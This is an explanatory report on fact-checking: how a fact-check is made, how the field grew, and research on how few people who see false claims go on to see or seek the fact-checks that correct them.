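# Can fact-checking keep pace with generative AI, and who sees fact-checks?

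## What is a fact-check, and how does it get to the public?

A fact-check is a published investigation of a specific public claim. It lays out the evidence for and against the claim and usually gives a verdict, such as "false" or "misleading". Most fact-checks come from fact-checking organisations, which are newsroom teams, charities and companies that publish them regularly. Much of what they examine is misinformation, which is false or misleading content, whether or not it is meant to deceive. Misinformation spread in order to deceive is called disinformation. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, has made convincing false material easy to produce, but a fact-check still takes a person hours or days.

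For most of the twentieth century, journalists used "fact-checking" to mean confirming the details of an article before it went to print. *Time* and *The New Yorker* set up the first departments for this work in the 1920s. Graves and Amazeen (2019), in *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism*, call it internal fact-checking. External fact-checking examines a claim that somebody has already made in public. It is more confrontational because the checker contradicts a politician or a newspaper by name, rather than correcting a colleague's mistakes before readers see them.

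Fact-checkers check discrete statements of fact, not opinions, though the line between the two is less clear than it sounds. *How we fact check*, from the British charity Full Fact, explains that the charity's staff also examine the assumption behind a claim, since a speaker can mislead with correct figures.

### One claim, step by step

On 23 April 2026, at a White House event, President Donald Trump said that the United States was producing more oil than Saudi Arabia and Russia combined. Six days later, the American site PolitiFact published *Does the U.S. produce more oil than Russia and Saudi Arabia combined* (Jacobson, 2026), which rated the statement "Mostly True". Jacobson dated most of the sources he listed, so a reader can follow his work almost day by day.

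Someone first had to choose the claim. *Our Process* (updated December 2025) describes how staff at FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, read talk-show transcripts, watch campaign advertisements and review nearly every remark the president makes. They try to give equal time to Republicans and Democrats. At Full Fact (2025), people take turns searching newspapers, websites and social media, and software spots repeats of claims the team has already checked. The team then weighs how prominent the speaker is, how often the claim recurs and how much harm it could do. A prime minister on national radio will usually take priority over a councillor on local radio. Trump's claim would have ranked high on prominence and repetition. He had said much the same at least seven times since 26 March, while tankers were stranded in the Strait of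 Hormuz and Americans worried about the price of petrol.

It would have ranked lower on harm, at least by the method of Peter Cunliffe-Jones, founder of Africa Check. His *Fact-checking what matters* (2026) asks checkers three questions. Would the claim, if people believed it, leave them with a substantially false understanding? Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm? And do those believers have the means and the motive to act? How many count as "enough" depends on the harm. Thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story about a child-abuse ring in the cellar of a Washington restaurant, and one of them attacked the restaurant. A consumer boycott, by contrast, needs thousands of people to act. A listener who overrates American oil output seems unlikely to do any damage.

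Next the checker traces the claim to its origin. Jacobson asked the White House for Trump's evidence, and a spokesperson replied that the United States was the world's largest producer and that output had hit record highs, which does not settle the comparison. The Energy Department sent a more useful reply, a chart from the Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, and Jacobson checked it against the agency's database. FactCheck.org puts the burden of proof on the speaker and drops the claim if the speaker's evidence holds up, so its output does not measure how often politicians are right. PolitiFact, by contrast, publishes favourable verdicts as well.

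Fact-checkers need other methods at this stage when a viral picture has no known author. In *PolitiFact's checklist for thorough fact-checking*, Holan (2022) recommends looking for a citation or fine print in the image, then running a reverse image search to find where else the picture has appeared online.

Gathering evidence, on Holan's checklist, also means reading earlier fact-checks on the topic, searching specialised databases and asking experts whether anyone they respect would disagree with them. Jacobson emailed two academics on 24 April and interviewed an energy finance analyst on 28 April. Most of the difficulty lay in the word "oil". The federal figures, in millions of barrels a day, came out differently for each way of counting:

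| What counts as oil | United States | Russia and Saudi Arabia together |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil only | 13.6 | 19.4 |
| Crude oil and natural gas liquids such as propane and butane | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| The above, plus other liquids such as ethanol, and the volume gained in refining | 23.6 | 21.7 |

Trump was right only on the broadest count. The experts told Jacobson that a broad count is a common way to compare countries, but only crude oil becomes petrol, and petrol was what most Americans had in mind. PolitiFact therefore rated the claim "Mostly True", one step below the top of its scale, which runs down to "Pants on Fire". Another careful checker could have given more weight to the crude oil row in the same table and chosen a harsher rating.

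Graves and Amazeen report that most fact-checking organisations use some kind of rating scale, while others reject scales as simplistic. Full Fact puts a written conclusion at the top of each article and leaves readers to weigh the evidence below it. Some academic critics argue that fact-checkers treat matters of interpretation as questions of fact. Scholars have reached sharply different conclusions about whether organisations give the same claim the same verdict, depending on which claims they examined and how they matched up the rating scales.

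Before a fact-check is published, someone other than its author reviews the draft. At FactCheck.org, four people who had no part in the reporting usually do this, and one of them checks the article line by line. At Full Fact, a second researcher reviews each piece, and the director may read the politically sensitive ones. After publication, Full Fact promotes the article on social media, lets partner news outlets reprint it, and asks politicians and journalists who got something wrong to correct the record.

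### From email hoaxes to a worldwide field

External fact-checking had precursors in print, including the "adwatch" stories in which American reporters of the 1990s scrutinized campaign commercials. It became a regular practice as the web grew. Snopes, launched in 1995, covered urban legends and email hoaxes, and Spinsanity began critiquing political rhetoric in 2001. Journalists then founded the sites that established the genre: FactCheck.org in 2003, and PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker in 2007. Newsmagazines were cutting back on internal checking over the same period. *Time* and *Newsweek* both closed their fact-checking departments in 1996.

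According to the Reuters Institute's *The Rise of Fact-Checking Sites in Europe*, Britain's Channel 4 News started what seems to have been Europe's first regular fact-checking effort, a blog for the 2005 general election, and French and Dutch journalists followed in 2008. Many of the newcomers, especially in eastern and southern Europe, were civil society groups without a newsroom, and some of these groups did not consider themselves journalists.

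The field was so varied that it needed a way to distinguish fact-checkers from partisans using the name. In 2015 practitioners formed the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism nonprofit. Its code of principles came out in September 2016, and 35 organisations from 27 countries signed, according to Full Fact's *International Factchecking Network Code of Principles*. Signatories make five commitments, which centre on non-partisanship and openness about their work, and outside assessors evaluate them every year. Under the IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, only legally registered organisations that regularly publish non-partisan reports may join.

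Signing the IFCN's code soon became a condition of paid work for Facebook. After the 2016 American election, amid alarm about "fake news", fact-checkers wrote an open letter to the company, now called Meta. In December it began a programme that paid IFCN signatories to check its users' posts. They chose and researched posts by their own methods and sent Meta a link to the finished article. Meta then showed the false posts to fewer people.

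This money shifted fact-checkers towards social media content, which rose from 5% of the world's fact-checks in 2016 to about two-thirds in 2020, according to figures in *From Public Reason to Public Health* (Graves, Bélair-Gagnon and Larsen, 2024). Practitioners call this work "debunking", and many who came to it from politics regard it as the lesser job. Meta's programme, the largest paid scheme that fact-checking has had, also exempted politicians and party organisations, so it did not cover fact-checks of a president's own words, like the one on oil.

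The *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), an annual tally by the Reporters' Lab at Duke University, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in June 2026, up from about 180 in 2016, though the number has slipped since 2024. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme. In *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society*, Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026) see the decision as a response to critics who call fact-checkers censors, a charge that fact-checkers reject. Many of the programmes that Meta funds in other countries were still running in June 2026, according to *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026), a report from the profession's annual conference.

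### Routes to an audience

A finished fact-check can reach people in several ways:

- Readers can visit the organisation's own site, or follow its newsletter and social media accounts.
- News outlets can reprint or broadcast it, as ITV News, Metro and Yahoo News signed up to do with the free fact-checks that the British news agency PA produced for a general election, Press Gazette reported.
- Search engines can pick it out with the help of ClaimReview, a tag that fact-checkers attach to an article so that software can read the claim, the speaker and the rating.
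- A social media platform can put a warning label, a notice that fact-checkers have found a post false or misleading, on the post itself.
- Users of X, formerly Twitter, can cite it in Community Notes, the short corrections that they write and rate themselves, and Meta has adopted a similar system in the United States.
- Someone who receives a doubtful message on WhatsApp can forward it to a tipline, a number that a fact-checking organisation runs, and get back any fact-check that matches.
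- A chatbot can draw on it when a user asks whether a claim is true, though such tools "can get it very wrong", as Full Fact (2025) warns in its annual review.

Fact-checkers control only their own sites, which few people visited when the Reuters Institute surveyed the field in 2016. Many independent organisations had thousands or tens of thousands of visitors a month, while a Spanish television programme with a fact-checking segment drew 1.5 to 2 million viewers every Sunday. Fact-checkers depend on other companies to reach larger audiences, and those companies can withdraw that access, as Meta did.

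### What keeping pace would mean

Coverage, the share of circulating false claims that get a fact-check, is one of four measurable things that decide whether fact-checking keeps pace with false material. Cunliffe-Jones puts the number of false claims at hundreds of thousands a day, online and offline, and Full Fact's staff say they can go through only "a tiny fraction" of what politicians, newspapers and social media users put out. Nobody has a complete list of false claims, so any figure for coverage is an estimate from a sample. A harmless mistake and a dangerous rumour also count equally towards coverage, so a team that chooses well which claims to check can do more good than its coverage suggests.

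A fact-check's speed is the time between a claim's appearance and the fact-check's publication. This depends on which appearance of the claim is counted. Jacobson's article came out six days after the remark it rated, but 34 days after the earliest similar remark on his list.

Reach is the share of people who see a fact-check, and most importantly the share among those who saw the false claim. Website traffic is a poor measure of reach, because an article can have a million readers who had never seen the claim.

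The last measure is effect on belief, meaning how much a fact-check changes what its readers think is true, and for how long. Researchers usually test this in experiments by showing a fact-check to some participants and not others.

The share of false beliefs that fact-checks correct depends on coverage, reach and persuasiveness multiplied together, so a low value for any one of them keeps the total low. As an invented example, suppose fact-checkers cover one in five false claims, one in ten of the people who saw a covered claim also see the fact-check, and half of those who had believed the claim then drop it. If covered claims are as widely seen and believed as the rest, fact-checks correct 1% of false beliefs, and doubling coverage would raise that only to 2%. A late fact-check has less reach because it misses people who have moved on, and cheap AI-made fakes can lower coverage by adding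 to the number of claims.

A fact-check can do some good even if hardly anyone reads it, because Meta shows posts found to be false to fewer people, which keeps some people from ever coming across the claim. Graves and his co-authors quote a description of this approach: "the goal is for people not to read the story."

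## How many people see fact-checks?

The most direct evidence available suggests that hardly anyone who reads a false story online goes on to read the fact-check of it. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2020) used browsing records rather than people's memories. Members of a YouGov polling panel had agreed to install software that logged the web pages they opened. The researchers analysed the logs of 2,525 adults from 7 October to 14 November 2016, weighted to resemble the American population.

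Nobody could judge the accuracy of every article in those logs, so the researchers judged websites instead. They used a list of 490 untrustworthy sites that an earlier team had drawn up, partly from the work of journalists and fact-checkers. This shortcut seems fair, because fact-checkers had found more than 93% of the articles they examined from these sites to be false.

Over those five and a half weeks, 44.3% of adults opened at least one article on an untrustworthy site. A smaller share, 25.3%, opened at least one article from PolitiFact, FactCheck.org, Snopes or *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two groups overlapped, as these figures for every 1,000 adults show:

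| | Visited a fact-checking site | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited an untrustworthy site | 186 | 257 | 443 |
| Did not | 67 | 490 | 557 |
| Total | 253 | 747 | 1,000 |

Of the 443 people who visited an untrustworthy site, 186 (42%) also visited a fact-checking site, compared with 12% of everyone else. Many of those who visited both kinds of site probably just read a lot of everything, since Guess and colleagues also found that the heaviest readers of ordinary news tended to visit untrustworthy sites most.

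The 42% is generous because it includes people who read a false story about one candidate and a fact-check about the other. The researchers also searched the logs for articles that a fact-checker had specifically found to be false or misleading. Of the 111 people who had read at least one, three (2.7%) had also read the fact-check of that article. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about half a percent to nearly 8%.

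Few readers seem to have looked for a fact-check. Supporters of the two main candidates visited Google within 30 seconds, as one of their next few pages, after only 2% of visits to untrustworthy sites, half the rate for ordinary news sites. People spent an average of 64 seconds on each false article, compared with 42 seconds on an article from an ordinary news site.

All of this describes web browsing on laptops and desktop computers in 2016. The researchers had phone data for only 19% of respondents, without full page addresses, and they could not see what Facebook put in anyone's feed. If someone scrolled past a friend's post quoting Snopes, or heard a newsreader repeat a PolitiFact verdict, the logs would not show it. The American Press Institute's *Estimating Fact-Checking's Effect* (2016) notes that other journalists often cite fact-checkers' conclusions. The 2.7% is a good measure of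 how many people read the fact-check itself, but it probably understates how many came across the correction in some form.

### Why a bigger audience may not mean more reach

The table above shows how much website traffic can differ from reach. The fact-checking sites had a total audience of 253 people and reached 186 of the 443 people who visited untrustworthy sites.

Suppose a promotion brought the fact-checking sites 67 new readers, raising their audience from 253 to 320. If all 67 had previously visited neither kind of site, reach among visitors to untrustworthy sites would stay at 42%. If they came instead from the 257 people who had visited only untrustworthy sites, that reach would rise to 57%. The fact-checking sites' own traffic counts would be the same in both cases.

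American fact-checking sites were already reporting heavy traffic in campaign seasons when the American Press Institute's study came out, and the browsing data are consistent with those reports. A quarter of American adults read fact-checks in under six weeks, which is a large audience for a specialised kind of journalism. Very few of those readers had come from the story that the fact-check was about.

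### Newer figures

Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, repeated the study four years later with 1,151 adults from the same YouGov panel. They covered the same weeks around election day, added browsing on phones and used a longer list of 1,796 untrustworthy sites. Only 13.1% of adults visited a fact-checking site, about half the share in 2016. The share who visited an untrustworthy site also fell, to 26.2%. Of those people, less than 30% also visited a fact-checking site, down from 42% in 2016.

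Visits to ordinary news sites barely changed, so people had not given up on news in general. One likely reason for the decline is that browser logs recorded less of what people saw. When someone scrolls through Facebook for an hour, the log records a single web address, however many rumours and corrections they see, and it records nothing from a phone app. Moore and colleagues suggest this may explain the fall in visits to untrustworthy sites, and it would apply equally to fact-checks. Facebook also accounted for a smaller share of visits to untrustworthy sites, down from 15.1% to 5.6%, perhaps because the company's measures against misinformation were working or because its users had stopped clicking on links.

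By 2020 platforms were also attaching warning labels to false posts, which people could see without visiting a fact-checking site. The 13.1% figure covers only visits to those sites, so the number of people who saw a fact-check somewhere was surely higher. Moore and colleagues had little chance of repeating the match between a false article and its own fact-check, because most of the addresses in their data named only the website. Their study appears to be the latest to use browsing data to count visits to fact-checking sites, and it predates the chatbots that people can now ask about a doubtful claim.

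Surveys can cover more countries than browser logs, but they depend on what people remember. *Misinformation, believability, and vaccine acceptance over 40 countries* reports a survey from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On average, fewer than half of the respondents who had seen a rumour said they had also seen a fact-check of it. Among all participants, 48.6% recalled a fact-check of the most widespread rumour, which was about drugs, and 40.3% recalled a fact-check of one about the weather. For each of the other rumours, the figure was 25% or less.

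Those shares are far higher than 2.7%, but the two studies measured different things. The survey counted any official source that confirmed or denied the rumour, including health ministry announcements as well as fact-checks. Few false claims get that much official attention. People who remember a ministry's general advice may also report having seen a correction of a particular rumour.

The most recent figures are self-reported by fact-checkers. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries in February 2026, and 137 of them answered a question about audience size. Of these, 62% said their audience had grown in 2025, 19% said it had stayed the same, 13.9% said it had shrunk and 5.1% were not sure. In the same year, 45.3% of organisations reported falling revenue and 38.3% cut full-time staff.

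These teams can see their own page views and follower counts, and more than four times as many reported growth as reported decline. Wishful thinking alone is unlikely to explain that gap. The answers about formats help explain how audiences could grow while website visits fell. Asked for the most effective ways to reach new people, 72.3% of organisations named short videos, while only 18.2% named long written reports, down from 24.3% a year earlier. More than a quarter had started or expanded a WhatsApp channel, and a browser log would miss most of this audience.

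But a self-reported rise doesn't show how much an audience grew. A small team that went from 10,000 to 11,000 followers counts as much as a broadcaster that lost a million viewers, so the total audience for fact-checks could have fallen in a year when most organisations grew. The question asked how "audience size" compared with the year before, and one team may have answered with website visitors and another with video views. An organisation that moved from articles to video may have compared readers in one year with views in the next, and a view can last only a few seconds. Organisations also have reason to look healthy to the funders they depend on, and any that had closed by February 2026 could not reply.

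Above all, the answers cannot show whether the new viewers had seen the false claims. An organisation's audience could grow even while it reached fewer of the people who had seen them. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025, fact-checkers there lost a way to show people their findings at the moment they saw a false post. A popular video channel may not reach the same people.

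### Who visits

The people who use fact-checking sites differ from the people who see the most misinformation. In *Who Uses Fact-Checking Sites?*, a survey of Americans, Robertson, Mourão and Thorson (2020) found that liberals and people who followed liberal or mainstream news were more aware of the sites, more positive about them and more likely to say they used them. Conservatives were less positive, and people who followed conservative news thought the sites were less useful. Hopp (2024), summarizing this and similar research, describes the typical user as younger, liberal and a frequent reader of news.

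The browsing logs show almost the opposite audience for untrustworthy sites. In 2016, the fifth of Americans with the most conservative reading habits made 62% of visits to these sites. In 2020, people aged 65 and over were about twice as likely as people under 30 to have visited one.

Politics may matter less than these contrasts suggest. Ray, Bhalla and Taneja (2025) argue in *Partisan news users in the United States and India on either side* that fact-checkers have the same problem as every small outlet. Audience researchers have long observed that small outlets have fewer users than popular ones and that those users are also less loyal, a pattern they call double jeopardy. Most of these users are heavy news users who sample many outlets, including the popular ones. People who follow little news stick to popular outlets and never visit fact-checking sites.

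To test this, the three researchers collected data in March 2021 on more than 7 million Twitter (now X) accounts that followed left-leaning outlets, right-leaning outlets or fact-checkers in the United States or India. In both countries and on both sides of politics, the fact-checkers' followers were mainly the heaviest users. Vu and Saling (2026), in *Trust the crowd*, describe a related result from a year of browsing by about 140,000 Americans, in which the top 1% of the panel made 65.3% of all visits to unreliable pages. They conclude from such findings that reach may limit fact-checking more than credibility does.

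This explanation fits the 2016 table, where people who visited untrustworthy sites were also more likely to visit fact-checking sites. Party can still matter, because heavy news readers can choose to avoid fact-checkers. The X study left out people who followed none of the chosen accounts, and people who follow an account may not read its posts. Still, if Ray and colleagues are right, winning over conservatives would not be enough to give fact-checkers a wide audience, because most people of any party read too little news to come across them.

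### Who shares

People who never visit a fact-checking site may still see fact-checks that others share, but sharing is uneven. Shin and Thorson (2017), cited by Ray and colleagues, found that partisans on Twitter selectively shared fact-checks that suited their own side. *Reinforcing Attitudes in a Gatewatching News Era*, which combined Facebook and Twitter records with a survey of 783 people, links sharing to age, ideology and political activity. The need for orientation, meaning the wish for guidance on a subject that matters to someone but leaves them unsure, predicted sharing more strongly than the intensity of a person's ideology did.

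Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, measured how widely fact-checks about the 2022 American midterm elections spread on Twitter. They searched Google for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsupported election rumours and found them for 63. They found 12,510 posts linking to a fact-check of one of those 63 rumours and 1,045,373 other posts about the same rumours. Posts linking to a fact-check made up 1.2% of the total.

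That figure counts posts, each of which may have ten readers or a million, and leaves out anyone who corrected a rumour without linking to a fact-check. It is a more reliable guide to who shared fact-checks. The researchers classed users as left-leaning or right-leaning if at least 80% of their reposts of political influencers came from that side. About 4% of left-leaning users in the data shared a fact-check, compared with 0.3% of right-leaning users and 0.4% of the rest.

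It would be easy to conclude that the left shares fact-checks and the right does not. The picture changes when each group's share of the fact-checks is set beside its share of the general talk about the rumours:

| Who posted | All posts on left-leaning rumours | Fact-checks of left-leaning rumours | All posts on right-leaning rumours | Fact-checks of right-leaning rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
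| Left-leaning users | 97% | 85% | 16% | 80% |
| Neutral users | 1% | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Right-leaning users | 1% | 9% | 74% | 10% |

Right-leaning users wrote 1% of the posts about the left's rumours, but 9% of the posts linking to fact-checks of them. Left-leaning users wrote 16% of the posts about the right's rumours and 80% of those linking to fact-checks of them. Both groups were much more active in sharing fact-checks when the other side was wrong, as Shin and Thorson's finding would predict. Left-leaning users had many more chances to do this because 113 of the 135 rumours were right-leaning. They also posted most of the fact-checks of their own side's rumours, though hardly anyone else was discussing those rumours.

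Among Twitter replies that contained a fact-check, 43% came from a left-leaning user answering a right-leaning user, and another 20% came from a neutral user answering a right-leaning one. Wack and colleagues found that right-leaning users hardly ever passed fact-checks to each other, which suggests that those who received one usually got it from an opponent in an argument.

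## Why do people seldom consult fact-checks in everyday news use?

People do not have to wait for an opponent to send them a fact-check, because they can look one up themselves. In early 2025 the Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at the University of Oxford, asked people in 48 countries and territories how they would check a doubtful news item. Newman, Ross Arguedas and colleagues (2025), in *Digital News Report 2025*, published the answers of 97,055 people. Respondents imagined that they had come across something important in online news, suspected it was false, misleading or fake, and decided to check it. They then ticked every place on a list where they would usually go:

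| Where people would go to check | Share |
|---|---|
| A news source they trust | 38% |
| An official source, such as a government website | 35% |
| A search engine | 33% |
| A fact-checking website | 25% |
| Someone they know and trust | 19% |
| Comments from other users | 18% |
| Wikipedia | 17% |
| Social media or a video network | 14% |
| An AI chatbot | 9% |
| Don't know | 13% |

A quarter is a lot for such specialised websites, and well above the 13% of Americans who opened one in the weeks around the 2020 election. In the Reuters Institute chapter on these answers, *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen warns that survey answers do not always match behaviour, partly because people like to look good, and that many of us may overestimate how often and how thoroughly we check things.

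Nielsen still thinks the 25% is important. He takes it to suggest that fact-checkers matter far more in moments of doubt than their small routine audiences imply. The answers do show that many people regard a fact-checking site as a sensible place to go. But respondents chose from a list, and some may have ticked an option they would never have thought of themselves. The figure could also be too low, because it leaves out people who would start with a search engine and then click on a fact-check. Of those who would search, 26% said they would look for news outlets in the results, and about as many said they would look for fact-checkers.

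The question also applied only after a person had noticed a claim, doubted it and decided to act. Suppose someone sees 100 news items in a week, suspects that five are false and decides to check one. Even if they always use a fact-checking site, they will open only one fact-check that week. Most of the reasons people seldom consult fact-checks concern the other 99 items.

### News that arrives unasked

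For the first time across the 48 markets, more people get news from social media and video networks (54%) than from news organisations' own websites and apps (51%), according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok said they generally see news there only when they are online for other reasons. X and YouTube were the only networks that more than half of users considered a useful way of getting news. Twelve percent of respondents got news only from social media and video networks, twice the share in 2020.

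Someone who opens Instagram to look at friends' photos is not looking for information about public affairs. A false claim that appears between two photos may leave an impression without the person ever thinking to check it.

Focus groups in Britain showed that people readily accept a claim that nobody challenges. In *Questioning Fact-Checking in the Fight Against Disinformation*, Kyriakidou, Cushion and colleagues (2022) held 14 online discussions with 52 people in spring 2021. They played three television clips about Boris Johnson's 2019 election pledge of 50,000 more nurses. About 18,000 of those were existing health service nurses whom the government hoped to retain. The ITV and BBC clips reported the pledge without questioning it, and participants seemed to accept it. After watching a Sky News clip that challenged the figure, participants unanimously called the pledge misleading and criticised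 the other two broadcasters for not questioning it. They knew they were taking part in research on news, so they were probably more alert than they would have been watching the news at home.

The communication scholar Timothy Levine uses the term "truth default" for people's tendency to assume that others are honest until something makes them suspicious. A person can believe nearly everything they read and still worry about fakes in general, so the truth default is compatible with surveys in which people express a great deal of suspicion. In 2026, 62% of the Reuters Institute's respondents were concerned about what is real and what is fake online. In a Hungarian poll, Political Capital's *Unlocking the Potential of Fact-Checking*, 73% said they had felt the need to verify a news item, though this includes people who had felt it only once.

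Doubt does not always lead people to a fact-check. Tulin, Hameleers and colleagues (2025), in *Why do Citizens Choose to Read Fact-Checks*, surveyed 19,037 people in 19 countries in spring 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Respondents rated ten statements about the war from "very certain it's false" to "very certain it's true". At the end, the researchers told them that fact-checks of all ten were available and let them choose which to see.

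Respondents who were certain that a statement was true were the most likely to ask for a fact-check of it, by about nine percentage points. Some of them may have expected the fact-check to prove them right. Unsure respondents were no more likely to ask than those who were certain that the statement was false, although the researchers had expected people to ask about the statements they were least sure of. Many people who ticked "uncertain" may not have cared much about the answer.

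### What a check costs

Even people who care need time to check claims. For *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) recorded 22 people as they checked an article about the film industry. The researchers wrote the article from a dataset of 1,724 films and planted six statistical claims in it: three true, two misleading and one that the data could not settle. Participants used a browser extension that put the dataset, a chart builder and two AI tools in a panel beside the text. They could check the planted claims or any others that interested them.

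Participants spent an average of 24.3 minutes and reached an average of 6.0 verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict. The quickest person took 12.5 minutes and the slowest 33.3. The Americans in the 2016 browsing data spent an average of 64 seconds on a false article, just over a quarter of the time participants took to check one claim. Even with this effort, participants recognised the two misleading claims as misleading in 15 of 29 verdicts.

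Several features of the study made checking easier than it is in ordinary life. The researchers supplied the right data and spent 20 minutes on an introduction and practice. The participants came from universities, and most were comfortable with charts and used AI daily. Other features added time. Participants had to think aloud, they knew that nobody was judging their speed, and the 24 minutes included reading the article and picking out claims. A study of 22 people and one article about films is too narrow to establish how long a typical reader would need to check a claim about vaccines or crime.

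A more basic limit is that participants did the checking themselves, which takes much more work than reading a published fact-check. The study therefore gives a rough idea of how much time a fact-check could save a reader. It also cannot show how many people would start checking on their own, since the researchers asked participants to check claims and paid them $10.

A participant in *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (2025), a study of adults of low socioeconomic status, said that a proper check would mean searching for the story on the YouTube channels of established news organisations and comparing several versions, which would take 15 to 20 minutes. That is one person's estimate, but it helps explain why participants rarely checked news systematically. They judged by instinct and, if still unsure, asked an elder, an educated relative or a religious leader.

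A fact-check saves time only if the reader can find one. Wack and colleagues found fact-checks for fewer than half of the midterm rumours they studied, so someone looking one up would more often than not have found nothing. After a few failed searches, a reader might reasonably stop looking.

People therefore seem to save their effort for news that affects them. One man in the British focus groups followed the BBC's fact-checking account on Twitter only at election time and during the party conference season. A woman had looked up vaccines on Full Fact's site before getting vaccinated. Another participant said he would research a story thoroughly if it affected his health or safety, but left most news unchecked "simply because I'm not interested". These cases fit Nielsen's point about moments of doubt, though they are few.

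The best evidence that people weigh the effort of reading a fact-check against its benefits comes from experiments. Graham and Porter (2025), in *Increasing Demand for Fact-Checking*, tried several ways of getting people to read fact-checks. Appeals to civic duty, social pressure and very small payments all worked, including on the people least likely to choose a fact-check and those most likely to consume misinformation. If a tiny payment can persuade someone, then reading a fact-check probably takes little effort, and people usually don't read them because they see even less to gain.

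### Better-known places to look

Many people could not name a fact-checker if they wanted one. Kyriakidou and colleagues also surveyed 1,065 people in Britain, through an online research company, about the country's main fact-checking services:

| Service | Had heard of it | Had used it once or twice | Used it regularly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC Reality Check | 31% | 18% | 4% |
| Full Fact | 11% | 6% | 4% |
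| Channel 4 FactCheck | 9% | 6% | 1% |

The sample was not representative. More than half of the respondents were under 35 and more than half had a degree, which if anything should have raised these figures, since highly educated people in the Reuters Institute's survey were more likely to name fact-checking sites. Similarly, most focus group participants understood what fact-checking was, but only six of the 52 knew that the BBC had its own service, and only one seemed to know all three.

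The same numbers are more hopeful when use is compared with awareness. Assuming that everyone who had used a service had also heard of it, 70% of the people who knew of BBC Reality Check had used it at least once, as had 74% of those who knew of Channel 4's FactCheck and 83% of those who knew of Full Fact. Using a service is one way of learning that it exists, so publicity alone would not turn 70% of newcomers into users. Even so, few people in this sample had heard of a fact-checker but never tried it.

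Britain is not unusual in this. The Reuters Institute found in 2025 that fact-checking brands were much less well known than news brands everywhere except the United States, where Snopes and PolitiFact are part of public debate. People who wanted to check something thought of the outlets they already used, which in Britain, Germany and Japan were mostly the public broadcasters. Left-leaning Americans named CNN, and right-leaning Americans named Fox News.

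Survey answers may understate how often people use fact-checks. A reader who goes to the BBC's website to check a rumour may land on an article by its fact-checking service, now called BBC Verify, but would probably tick "a news source I trust" when surveyed.

People usually rely on their own judgement before turning to any outlet. Kyriakidou and colleagues draw on a framework by the communication scholar Edson Tandoc and his co-authors, in which people first assess the message and its source themselves and look elsewhere only if they are still unsure. Interview and survey studies in other countries have found much the same. In one survey in Taiwan, most respondents relied on their own evaluation and only a minority used fact-checks. In another study, however, Americans used fact-checkers about as much as Google.

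In the 2025 survey, people under 35 were about as likely as older people to name a fact-checking site as a place to look (24% against 25%). They were more likely to name other users' comments (22% against 17%), social media or video networks (21% against 12%) and chatbots (13% against 7%).

None of these surveys recorded the order in which people would try their chosen sources. More people name trusted news than fact-checkers, but this doesn't prove that trusted news comes to mind first. It probably does, given the low recognition of fact-checkers' names.

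### Distrust of fact-checkers

Some people know about fact-checkers but avoid them. Conservative Americans think less of fact-checking sites than liberals do, and the Reuters Institute found a smaller gap in the same direction across its 48 markets, where 31% of people on the left chose a fact-checking site, compared with 27% in the centre and 25% on the right.

Hostility to fact-checking was uncommon in Britain. Of the 542 respondents to whom Kyriakidou and colleagues put further questions, 82% wanted broadcasters to fact-check politicians more, including 87% of Labour voters and 78% of Conservative voters. Only 6% wanted less. The doubters mostly distrusted the broadcasters. A Conservative voter over 65 thought broadcasters checked the politicians they disagreed with and spared the rest, while a Labour voter in a focus group said every channel was on "someone's payroll". Kyriakidou and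 colleagues attribute the lack of a partisan split to Britain's impartiality rules, and the result may not hold in countries without such rules.

General suspicion of the media can also make fact-checks seem unnecessary, since fact-checkers are journalists too. In a German interview study, people were already so critical of the media that they saw no need for a fact-checker.

Tulin and colleagues found that the more respondents sympathised with Russia, the fewer fact-checks they chose, which could reflect distrust. The gap between the least and most sympathetic respondents was about 14 percentage points. The more sympathetic respondents chose fewer fact-checks of both pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian statements. If they had only wanted to avoid bad news about their own side, they would still have read fact-checks of pro-Ukrainian statements, which might have proved them right. A low opinion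 of fact-checkers would explain this, but so would a lack of interest in the subject.

Many Americans see fact-checkers as partisan, but this does not seem to be what keeps most of them from reading fact-checks. In two studies, Graham and Porter found little evidence that a fact-checker's partisan reputation affects people's willingness to read its work.

### People who follow little news

The political gap in the 2025 survey is much smaller than the gap between respondents who could say where they stood politically and those who could not. One in five could not, a larger group than either the left or the right (15% each). Nielsen interprets this answer as often a sign of distance from politics, or even alienation. Only 16% of this group would go to a fact-checking site, and 29% did not know where they would go.

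| Group | Would go to a trusted news source | Would go to a fact-checking site |
|---|---|---|
| Low formal education | 29% | 19% |
| High formal education | 46% | 30% |
| On the left | 44% | 31% |
| In the centre | 41% | 27% |
| On the right | 42% | 25% |
| No stated leaning | 24% | 16% |

In every row, roughly two people named a fact-checking site for every three who named a trusted news source. People with little formal education are less likely to name news outlets, official sources and search engines as well as fact-checkers, so they are not avoiding fact-checkers in particular. Nielsen found much the same among people on low incomes. The ratio is slightly above two-thirds on the left and slightly below it on the right, so politics may have a modest effect of its own.

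By a rough calculation, the overall share of people naming fact-checking sites would rise only from 25% to about 26% if right-leaning people named them as often as left-leaning people do. It would rise to about 28% if people without a stated leaning did so. Newman and colleagues note that online panels tend to under-represent older and poorer people, so the survey may have missed some of the people who are least likely to check anything.

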